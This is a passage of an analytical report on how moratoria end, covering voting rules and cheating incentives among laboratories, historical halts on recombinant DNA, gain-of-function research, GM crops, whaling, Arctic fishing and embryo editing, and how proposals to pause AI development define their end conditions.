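The five laboratories could also vote. The table uses the same error rates, 10% for wrongly judging the method safe and 20% for wrongly objecting.

| Votes needed to resume | Chance of resuming when it is unsafe | Chance of staying halted when it is safe |
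|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

A simple majority greatly reduces both kinds of error. Whether to require more votes depends on how much worse a premature restart is than a needless extension. If the method was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, requiring four votes is better than three when a premature restart is more than about 25 times as bad. Unanimity is better than four votes only when it is more than about 900 times as bad. (Some real treaties also choose a threshold between a majority and unanimity.)

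If each party estimates when the moratorium should end, a majority vote selects the median estimate, so one extreme estimate has little effect. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that parties defer to such a vote even if they privately disagree with the result.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas leave open who should vote. Counting only parties able to resume could bias the result, because some people who thought the work was dangerous will never have built a laboratory and so would have no vote. Including a party that intends to go ahead whatever the outcome seems unfair to those who will comply. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that better coordination can strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. Five leading firms that jointly decide when to resume might be tempted to choose a date that suits themselves.

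### What a lone dissenter should conclude

Parties that can't hold a vote can still allow for the curse. Suppose again that the method was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any laboratory assessed it. A laboratory that judges it safe should put the chance that it is safe at 89%, but if the other four have all judged it unsafe, the chance is below 2%. The laboratory should consider the case in which the other four have judged the method unsafe, because when any laboratory can resume alone, holding back matters only if the others would also hold back.

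In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, a party acting alone should proceed whenever it estimates that the benefits exceed the harm. If two parties can act, each should proceed only if it estimates a net benefit of more than about half the size of a typical error. With four parties, the estimate must exceed a full typical error. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice. But the unilateralist's curse isn't inevitable, and a later LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, objects to treating it as a flaw that affects every kind of agent.

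If all five must consent, the same reasoning can make the veto useless. A member who thinks the method is unsafe may notice that her objection matters only if the other four want to resume. In that case the method is 99.9% likely to be safe, so she votes to resume. If all five reason this way, nobody objects even when all are worried.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this problem in a model of juries, where requiring unanimity can make a jury more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty. In response, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity when jurors can communicate before voting. A moratorium committee should therefore have its members report what they have found before anyone votes.

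### When the parties make the same mistake

Sharing evidence lets each party correct errors that the others have noticed. But if all five laboratories rely on the same flawed test, they are likely to make the same mistake. In the extreme case they always agree, so five votes give no more information than one. The chance of resuming an unsafe method is then 10% and the chance of blocking a safe one is 20%, whichever voting rule they use.

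Suppose the laboratories all make the same judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise. If any laboratory can resume alone, the chance of a premature restart falls from 41% to 25%. If all must consent, the chance of a wrong veto falls from 67% to 44%. Under majority rule, the chance of a premature restart rises from 0.9% to 5.4%. Correlated errors therefore make mistakes less likely under the first two rules but remove much of the advantage of voting.

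Laboratories can make the same mistake without speaking to one another. *Jury Theorems* points out that one answer to a yes-or-no question is often easier to recognise than the other. For example, if a danger appears only after years of use, all five laboratories may miss it. A committee would then learn more from one investigator who tests the method differently than from five more who repeat the first test.

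If all the parties are too cautious, the unilateralist's curse can help by making it more likely that somebody will go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess unilateral action helped them. This is a fair answer, but it means a committee needs to know which way its members tend to err before it can choose a rule.

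### A rival's progress as a clock

Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised uranium might produce an enormous explosion and resolved to tell nobody. He ended this personal moratorium when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project, and later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

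In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the "surgical pause", a proposal that the leading AI developer use its lead over rivals to pause. It should stop just before its systems become dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced systems, and wait almost as long as its lead lasts. If the rival is two years behind, Alexander puts the right length at 1.9999 years. The leader could do this without anyone else's agreement, although an agreement might allow a longer pause.

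The obvious problem, as Alexander says, is that the leader may not know how large its lead is or when its systems are about to become dangerous. Suppose a launch by the leader today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A launch by its less careful rival would carry a 40% risk. The leader thinks its lead is two years, but it is equally likely to be anything from one to three years.

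A one-year pause is certain to end before the rival launches, and it lowers the risk to 18%. A pause of almost two years has an even chance of letting the rival launch first, and the overall risk is about 28%, higher than with no pause. The leader should pause for one year, the shortest its lead could be. A longer pause makes sense only if the rival's launch would carry a risk below about 22%.

Misjudging the danger point is also harmful. If the leader stops a year's work too early and waits two years, the rival catches up when both are a year's work away from the danger, and the leader has used up its lead studying weaker systems. If the leader stops too late, it has already built the dangerous system. Proponents recommend caution about both unknowns, but caution about the danger point means stopping earlier, which makes the lead more likely to run out too soon.

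Nora Belrose, quoted in *Pause For Thought*, argues that a group of countries that pauses also faces a deadline for lifting the pause, because AI progress continues elsewhere. As other countries catch up, pressure to resume grows, which makes it hard to lift the pause gradually. She expects the pausing countries to quarrel over when to lift it, perhaps violently.

### Cheating on a joint halt

Rivals could avoid this race by agreeing to stop together, but each would then be tempted to cheat. Suppose two laboratories agree to a halt. Each year that both keep to it is worth 3 to each. If both break it, they race, and the year is worth 1 to each. If only one secretly resumes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in a single year each laboratory does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer a halt that held to a race.

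Repetition can give each laboratory a reason to keep the halt. Suppose a breach always comes to light after a year, and both laboratories race from then on. If the chance that the halt continues for another year is q, keeping it is worth 3/(1 − q) on average and breaking it is worth 5 + q/(1 − q). Keeping it is better if q is above one half, which means the halt's expected length is more than two years, counting the present one.

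Verification often misses breaches. If inspectors have only a probability d of discovering a breach each year, the laboratories will keep the agreement if they expect it to last more than

1 + 1/d

years. That is five years if inspectors have a 25% chance of catching a breach, and eleven if they have a 10% chance. The formula works equally well in months. A halt that is expected to last six months needs inspectors who would catch a breach at least 20% of the time each month. Weak inspection is therefore a particular problem for short halts, because a cheat has little future cooperation to lose.

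*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, an online essay written during the 2023 debate over a six-month pause, predicts that laboratories would publicly join a moratorium but secretly continue their research, leaving the most secretive and paranoid groups in control of the technology. Several readers replied that few laboratories could train such systems at the time, that chips can be traced, and that secret work would need many employees, any of whom might reveal it. One added that if the three leading laboratories stopped and the fourth cheated, powerful AI would still be delayed, because the fourth was further behind and secrecy would slow it down.

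Another reader questioned whether cheating would benefit the cheat at all. He compared AI developers to people who are paid to push a bus towards a cliff with their own children on board, and argued that anyone who understands the danger will stop pushing, whatever the others do. In the example above, suppose cheating has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that the cheat values at −10. Cheating is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 3 from a halt that both keep. Someone replied that the cliff is hidden in fog, that most of the people pushing seem to doubt it exists, and that one of them is enough to keep the bus moving. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies here too, and the pay gives each person a further reason to push.

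Detection may also become harder as a halt goes on, because the equipment gets cheaper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes several overlapping verification methods. According to the paper, these would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them today, but advances in AI could weaken them. If the yearly chance of catching a breach fell from 50% to 10%, the parties would have to expect eleven more years of cooperation instead of three.

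### As the end date approaches

If both laboratories know that the halt ends after ten years, neither has future cooperation to lose by cheating in the tenth, so both cheat that year. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, so keeping the agreement then gains them nothing later, and they cheat that year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the halt collapses at the start.

Real people rarely reason all the way back to the beginning. When they play games like this for money, they often cooperate until near the end. A known end date does weaken cooperation in a real moratorium as it approaches, but, unlike in the model, the gain from cheating also shrinks. A laboratory that cheats a month before the end date gets at most a month's head start, while one that cheats in the first year may get ten years.

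The parties could also agree on penalties that continue after the halt ends. Governments could, for instance, refuse a licence to any laboratory that had broken the halt. In the example, cheating in the final year gains 2. If inspectors have a 25% chance of discovering it, a later penalty worth more than 8 would remove the reason to cheat that year, and the backward reasoning would not start.

Another way is to leave the end date uncertain. Suppose the parties review the halt every year, with an 80% chance of renewing it. The halt would then last five years on average, long enough to deter cheating if inspectors catch at least a quarter of breaches each year. In the same model, a fixed five-year term would unravel if there were no later penalties. But each yearly review gives people who want a permanent halt another chance to extend it.

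### How three kinds of pause expire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares three ways to pause AI, which differ mainly in who could end them.

The first option is for the leading developer to pause and use up some of its lead. This pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. The competitor might agree to stop too, but the more developers reach the same point, the harder it is to keep everyone waiting. Bostrom estimates that any lead is now only a few months. How much a short pause achieves depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, three months would reduce a 20% risk only to 19.5%. At the 70% a year that Bostrom assumes just after the system first exists, three months would reduce it to under 15%.

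A government moratorium can last longer because domestic competitors can't end it by catching up, though foreign competition would still put pressure on the government to lift it. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is also more likely to outlast its purpose. A national security exemption could let the military continue the work with less public scrutiny. The moratorium would then end at different times for civilians and the military.

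An international prohibition with strict enforcement also removes that pressure. Bostrom considers it the most likely of the three to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. With weak enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative countries or in secret. He sees more promise in a limited agreement if the United States and China are level. They could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

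The better a pause prevents cheating, the less competition will do to end it. A leader that pauses alone hardly needs to set an end date, because the pause will end when a rival catches up. A well-enforced worldwide pause needs a rule for ending it, and its members should agree on that rule before they join, while each can still refuse.

### Different people want different dates

Better evidence can't settle every disagreement about the date, because people have different interests. Suppose five countries agree on all the facts, but their citizens have on average 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years left to live. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk from launching is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year, their best launch dates are 4.3, 7.2, 9.4, 11.2 and 12.7 years away.

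If any country can launch alone, the launch comes after 4.3 years, and people with 60 years left lose about 100 years of life expectancy compared with their own best date. If all five must consent, it comes after 12.7 years, and people with 20 years left lose about 120 years. A majority vote would choose 9.4 years, which reduces these losses to about 12 and 54 years respectively. The voting rule moves the date by more than eight years even though nobody in this example has made a mistake.

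Wealth divides people too. The poor have more to gain from a successful launch, so they should want it sooner. Bostrom notes that what people say they want may not match these interests, since some may want an early launch for profit or glory.

For an experimental drug, this conflict has a partial solution, because a dying patient can take the drug now while a healthy one waits for more trials. But a launch that could kill everyone has to happen on the same day for all the groups. How much weight each group's claim deserves is a moral question.

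## How past moratoria ended or were extended

The imaginary laboratory committee could choose between year 14 and year 15 because it knew its risks to a fraction of a percentage point. People who impose real moratoria seldom have such precise figures, so they have had to find other grounds for ending them. Molecular biologists once ended a moratorium after seven months, while the members of the International Whaling Commission have kept their limit on commercial whaling at zero for forty years.

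### Recombinant DNA: seven months

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, because they feared that bacteria carrying such DNA might spread disease. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The halt was to last until scientists had either assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Berg and his colleagues also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

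About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, because hardly anyone had done them. They ranked the experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For the riskier work, they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, with a handful of people dissenting, they agreed that most of the work should resume on these terms. They kept a few experiments on hold, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

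The halt was short largely because of the word "or" in its end condition. Measuring the danger could have taken many years, but a roomful of experts could agree on precautions in four days. (The weakened bacteria took more than a year to build, so experiments that required them had to wait longer.)

It also helped that the scientists involved were few, worked mostly in the United States and expected to resume soon after the meeting. Thorsteinson lists these advantages in an online comment, where he doubts that AI researchers could do the same. He adds, without giving a source, that the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme kept splicing DNA throughout.

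The NIH guidelines that ended the moratorium have lasted far longer than the moratorium did. NIH has revised them many times but only recently began replacing them. In August 2026, it published a draft successor that covers all biological hazards (NIH 2026).

### Bird flu: sixty days that became a year

Flu researchers also halted their own work. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced in *Pause on Avian Flu Transmission Research* that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to give scientists and governments time to discuss the work at an international forum.

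The pause was due to lapse on 20 March, but in February experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva agreed that it should continue, and the researchers kept to it. It ended on 23 January 2013, when 40 researchers published *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They argued that the pause had achieved its aims in some countries, because governments there had set conditions for the work to go ahead. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, were to wait until American officials had set their own conditions. The officials published their rules for funding the work the next month.

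The pause was planned to last sixty days, which was enough time to hold a meeting, but governments needed much longer to decide which precautions to require and which projects to fund. Once resumption depended on those decisions, the original end date mattered little. The people who announced the end of the pause also wanted to do the experiments, so sceptics had little reason to rely on their judgment that the benefits justified the risk, even though it may have been right.

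### The American funding pauses of 2014 and 2025

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October that year, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily.

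The US pause on funding for certain gain-of-function research had no end date. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy after wide consultation, so it would continue if officials did nothing. An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The pause continued for another eleven months, until the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest projects individually on 19 December 2017. It had lasted 38 months.

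Some of the work had resumed long before the pause ended. Officials could make exceptions for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that it had affected 21 projects and that NIH had allowed ten of them to continue.

Officials could meet the end condition by writing a policy, without showing that the research was safe, and people still dispute whether it is. This condition was easier to meet than a safety test, but it made the length of the pause depend on how fast officials wrote the policy.

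Officials were slow to write a replacement policy the second time too. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that a 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day and that universities had prepared for it. The suspension was to last until there was "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", according to a White House statement in Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) announced that officials had 120 days to write one, which gave them until 2 September.

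NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) put the order into effect in June. According to the terms quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest "at least until implementation of the new policy".

No policy had appeared by September 2025. Reason (2025) asked the White House science office about the new rules and got no reply. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. The White House released it eight days later, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

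Even then the suspension continued. Under the policy, it stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and established an independent body to review projects. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October, and guidance for research institutions within 120 days, by 17 November. (Another passage gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance.) NIH promised in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspension would end as soon as the guidance and the review body were in place. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the research as paused.

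When the suspension ends, federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research will remain prohibited indefinitely, though officials must review the policy at least every four years. Work that only might make a pathogen more dangerous will need a form of approval. Researchers and their institution must first weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. The independent body should then give its advice within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent cases. Much will depend on how its members separate the two categories, because "dangerous" research includes any with a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes, while the other category covers research that "could potentially" lead to the same outcomes.

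The 120-day deadline in 2025 applied only to the officials writing the policy. The suspension continued whether or not they met it, so missing it did them little harm, while researchers waited more than ten extra months. If the suspension had lapsed on the 120th day, the officials would have had a strong reason to finish on time, but if they had still been late, the research would have restarted without the new rules.

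### Swiss genetically modified crops: five extensions

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a moratorium that would lapse automatically after five years. It banned the commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops and the farming of GM animals for food. Scientists could still run field trials under strict controls, and shops could sell GM food. Parliament has since extended the moratorium several times, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, and it will now last until at least the end of 2030, 25 years after the vote.

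| New end date | Reason or occasion for the extension |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | More time for scientific research |
| End of 2017 | Parliament renewed it during debates on farm policy for 2014–2017 |
| End of 2021 | Time to work out how GM and other crops could coexist |
| End of 2025 | Time to write rules for gene editing and other new breeding techniques |
| End of 2030 | The law on those techniques wasn't ready |

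The Swiss Federal Council opened a consultation on the first extension of Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops in December 2008, when the moratorium still had almost two years to run (*Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*, 2008). The next summer, it explained that three more years would "win time" to develop the science (*GMO-free agriculture*, 2009). In 2012, a national research programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification itself, but it also concluded that the GM crops then on the market would bring Swiss farmers little profit. Parliament then extended the moratorium despite the finding of no harm.

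The debate over Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops had shifted by the time the government sought to continue it to 2021. The Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* gives the government's reasons. Ministers wanted to protect farmers who avoided GM crops, preserve consumers' freedom of choice and work out how to define areas where other farmers could grow them. In 2016 they proposed such areas to Parliament, which rejected them but kept the extension. The government also said it would prepare a legal framework if consumers became more willing to accept GM products and farmers showed a real interest in growing them. In effect, this made ending the moratorium conditional on demand, and neither consumers nor farmers have shown much.

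Gene editing then raised a question that hadn't existed in 2005, which was whether the moratorium should cover gene-edited plants. The lower house rejected motions to exempt them, according to VLOG, a German association for food made without GM ingredients. The house also wanted a report within four years on the coexistence of GM and non-GM crops and on who should pay when GM crops contaminate others, according to GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021). In spring 2022 both chambers agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2025 and told the government to propose rules for new breeding techniques by mid-2024, as the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* reported.

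In September 2024, with Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) due to run out, the government was still planning a special law, which it hoped to bring to Parliament in early 2026. A committee of the upper house backed a two-year extension to cover the gap, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*. Parliament settled on five years, which Swissinfo said was to avoid a "legal vacuum" when the old moratorium ended. The lower house voted for the extension in March 2025 by 153 to 42, with one abstention, according to the Bluewin report *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). Wild beim Wild, an animal-protection website, says the longer term also gives members of Parliament more time to follow the European Union's changes to its own rules.

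A rule requiring a new reason each time would have blocked few of these extensions. The first reason was scientific, followed by coexistence and then gene editing, a technology nobody had when the moratorium began. Some of these reasons were good. Gene editing, for example, differs from what voters had considered in 2005. The latest reason is weaker, because the government needed the extra time to finish a task that Parliament had set it at the previous extension.

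Extending the moratorium was also easier than starting it, because the original halt required a popular vote on the constitution, while Parliament could prolong it by amending an ordinary law. Still, the end dates made politicians return to the subject every few years. When Parliament extended the moratorium to 2025, for example, it told the government to propose rules for new breeding techniques.

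### Commercial whaling: three-quarters of the votes

On 23 July 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catches to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. They agreed to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest and then to consider other limits. But the zero limit itself had no expiry date, and setting a new limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. (So did the decision of 1982, which passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than it needed.)

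The members of the International Whaling Commission had not changed the catch limit by 1990. The Commission's scientists developed a method for calculating catches that wouldn't endanger the whales, and the members accepted it in 1994. By then, many governments also wanted an inspection system before anybody resumed hunting. They had good reason, because Russian scientists had just revealed that Soviet whalers had hidden well over 100,000 kills. Talks on inspection broke down in 2006.

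In 2006, the members of the International Whaling Commission passed a resolution, by 33 votes to 32, declaring the moratorium on commercial whaling no longer necessary. The resolution couldn't change catch limits, which would have required a three-quarters majority, or 49 of those 65 votes. Under simple majority rule, commercial whaling might have resumed then. In 2018, Japan proposed a way to allow some commercial catches and lost by 41 votes to 27, so that proposal would have failed under simple majority rule too.

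The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling ended at different times for three countries that wanted to hunt, and remained in force for everyone else. A member that formally objects to a new limit by the deadline doesn't have to follow it, and Norway used this rule to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission, rejoined with a reservation about the moratorium and resumed in 2006. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

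The whaling treaty also lets governments license the killing of whales for research. Japan killed thousands in the Antarctic under such permits and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme at the time did not qualify as whaling for scientific purposes. People can use a research exemption to continue what they were doing before a moratorium.

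### Central Arctic Ocean fishing: renewal by silence

As the sea ice retreats, fishing fleets may soon be able to reach the high seas around the North Pole. Nobody has fished there commercially or knows how many fish there are. In October 2018 nine countries and the European Union signed an agreement to keep their fleets out until there are rules for managing a fishery. It took effect on 25 June 2021 for an initial term of 16 years, until June 2037. After that, it renews for five years at a time unless one of the ten parties formally objects at least six months before the current term ends.

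The halt on Arctic fishing renews automatically, but any party can end it by sending a letter. A party with fishing interests might use this power to demand concessions before each renewal. By contrast, a little over a quarter of the voters can prolong the whaling moratorium indefinitely.

The parties can reconsider the moratorium before 2037. They committed to a joint research programme and to meeting at least every two years, partly to consider whether the evidence justifies negotiating fishing rules. They can also allow limited exploratory fishing under conditions they agree on. These terms were probably easier to accept because no fleet had to give up an existing catch. If trawlers had been working there for decades, the ten parties might have wanted a shorter moratorium or none.

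### Heritable genome editing: consensus or a calendar

Scientists can edit the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child would pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier and four colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium in *Don't Edit the Human Germ Line*. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that laboratory research could continue, but that using such editing to make babies would be irresponsible until questions of safety and effectiveness were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

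The summit's organisers had no power to enforce these conditions and named nobody to decide when they had been met. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

*Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, published by Eric Lander and 17 colleagues in March 2019, proposed a moratorium that combined a fixed term with conditions. Governments would pledge to allow no births from edited embryos for a set period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, allowed around two years for international discussion, evaluated the case openly and established that its society broadly agreed. Any country could also keep its moratorium permanently. Governments never collectively adopted the plan.

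"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing", published in Nature in 2019, suggested a fixed term of about five years. If countries had adopted the moratorium that year, the term would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and allied organisations called for a ten-year moratorium because they considered the methods not yet safe enough. Later that year two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would study embryo editing.

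"Broad societal consensus" is much harder to recognise than the end of a ten-year period. About 56% of Swiss voters backed the moratorium on GM crops, but the summit's statement doesn't specify whether 56% in favour of embryo editing would be enough, or whether the relevant society is one country or the whole world. A determined opponent can always cite the disagreement they are helping to prolong as proof that there is no consensus. The requirement in the 2019 plan is narrower, since it applies to one use in one country, but the plan doesn't specify how to measure agreement either.

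The consensus condition, unlike a fixed end date, takes into account objections that aren't about safety. Some people oppose heritable editing because they fear it will lead to inequality or change what parents expect of children, and ten years of safety research won't resolve those concerns.

American law sets a much shorter term. Since December 2015, Congress has included a provision in its yearly spending law that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial in which a woman would become pregnant with a genetically edited embryo. The provision lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee put it back within two weeks.

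This halt legally expires every year, but members of Congress renew it by copying the previous year's text into a bill they have to pass anyway. Anyone who wants it to end has to persuade them to remove that text. A clause written to expire can therefore continue by default. A separate vote on the provision would make its supporters defend it each time, as the Swiss dates do to some extent.

### Which moratoria ended sooner

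The table leaves out the calls for a worldwide halt to heritable editing, because governments never adopted one.

| Moratorium | Stated end | If nobody acts | Was research exempt? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better assessment or containment | Continues | No, for the listed experiments | Ended after 7 months |
| H5N1 transmission studies, 2012 | 60 days | Lapses | No | Ended after a year, slightly later in the US |
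| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | New policy | Continues | By individual exception | Ended after 38 months |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | New policy in operation | Continues | No | In force after 18 months |
| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | 5 years | Lapses | Yes | Extended five times, to 2030 |
| Commercial whaling, voted 1982 | Review by 1990 | Continues | Yes, by permit | In force |
| Central Arctic fishing, 2021 | 16 years | Renews for 5 years | Yes | First term runs to 2037 |
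| US trials of embryo editing, 2015 | 1 year | Lapses | Yes, in the laboratory | Renewed repeatedly |

In these cases, moratoria set to expire automatically did not tend to end earlier than the others. There were three of them, and all were extended. Two of the others, which would have continued unless someone acted, ended within a little over three years. The automatic expiry can hardly have affected the latest Swiss extension, which the lower house backed by more than three to one.

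Narrow conditions for ending a moratorium look more useful. The three halts that ended did so after scientists or officials agreed on rules for doing the work, and nobody first had to prove that the work was safe. But a narrow condition helps only if somebody meets it. The American officials who began a new pause in 2025 had a similar condition and took more than a year to write the policy, and the whaling commissioners never finished their inspection rules.

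The four halts with a general exemption for research are all still in force, while all three that have ended stopped research. This is surprising, because research that continues during a halt should produce the evidence for ending it. One possible explanation is that researchers who can't work have a stronger reason to agree on terms for resuming than those who can continue their experiments. It is at least as likely that the exemption made no difference, because the four halts still in force restrict farming, hunting, fishing and medicine, where many more people have a stake in the outcome than in a dispute among virologists.

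Eight cases are not enough to show which of these explanations is right. They are well-known examples chosen for their variety, so they may leave out moratoria that ended quietly on the planned day. The American virus pauses and the one that flu researchers began in 2012 concern much the same experiments, so they aren't independent cases. The Arctic agreement has not yet reached the first date on which it could expire.

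How long a moratorium lasts doesn't show whether it was a success or a mistake. Swiss farmers seem to have lost little by not growing GM crops, and several whale populations, including many humpback populations, have grown a great deal since large-scale hunting stopped. Whether either of these long moratoria should have ended sooner depends on what would have happened if it had. The flu researchers ended their pause after a year, but 21 months later the American government stopped funding many of the same experiments.

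## How proposals to pause AI say the pause should end

No government has yet ordered a general halt to the training of advanced AI, so there is no completed halt to study. Proposals for one date back to 2021, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own training in 2026. Most of the proposals describe how a halt should begin in more detail than who would end it, on what evidence, and what would happen if nobody decided.

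### Halts with a date

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called on laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months". Laboratories and independent experts were to use that time to write shared safety protocols, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter did not make finishing the protocols a condition for resuming, and it named nobody to settle the dispute that Villasenor predicted would arise at the end of the pause. If the pause had been voluntary, each laboratory would presumably have decided for itself when to resume.

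In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium "until 2050" on synthetic phenomenology, research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that such machines might suffer in huge numbers.

Metzinger's moratorium would lapse in 2050 if nobody acted, but he expected people to revise it. He proposed a research programme that could lead to an earlier repeal, a strict ban after 2050, or finer rules about which kinds of machine experience are acceptable. So 2050 works more like a review date, set 29 years ahead, than an expiry date. He named no body to carry out the review. Its evidence would have to come mainly from theory and from the study of people and animals, because the moratorium forbids building machines that might have experiences.

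### Halts with a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no set end date. They say nobody should lift it before there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would continue by default until both conditions were met. Strictly, it could continue even after that, since the statement doesn't say that meeting them is enough to end it.

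A poll could measure public support, if somebody chose a threshold. Scientific consensus is harder to reach, because scientists would have to agree about a system they are not allowed to build. They could study weaker systems, but they would argue about whether the results apply to the stronger one. Suppose consensus means that 90% of AI researchers agree. If 60% have doubts at the start, and half of the remaining doubters change their minds each year, researchers would reach consensus in the third year. If 15% will never be persuaded, they would never reach it.

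Other proposals use tests to decide when a pause should start and end. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and was then called ARC Evals, suggested in 2023 that each developer write a "responsible scaling policy". The developer would state in advance which dangerous abilities its safeguards could handle. If tests found that a system had dangerous abilities beyond those, the developer would stop deploying or scaling up its systems "until protective measures improve".

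A developer whose model is good at breaking into power grids can resume work once its safeguards are strong enough for that model and that danger. This condition is much narrower than safety in general. However, under a voluntary policy, the developer judges its own safeguards and can rewrite the policy during the pause.

### Halts with no stated term

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), didn't sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for *Time* that March, he wrote that a moratorium on large training runs should be "indefinite and worldwide". He thought making superhuman AI safe, in the limited sense that it wouldn't kill everyone, might well take thirty years or more. He also wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training and lower the cap as algorithms improved, whereas most people who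 imagine a pause ending in stages expect the cap to rise.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, again set no fixed length for the pause. They doubt that today's researchers can solve the alignment problem, and have more hope for people made more intelligent through biotechnology. If they are right, no test of an existing AI system would show when to resume.

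MIRI's draft agreement for a worldwide halt comes closer to having an end condition. The halt would last "until AI development can proceed without these risks", which include human extinction and misuse. Taken literally, this requires showing that no risk remains, which nobody could ever do. But the drafters also want leaders to compare pauses of different lengths, which suggests that governments would judge how much risk is acceptable, and the halt would continue until they did.

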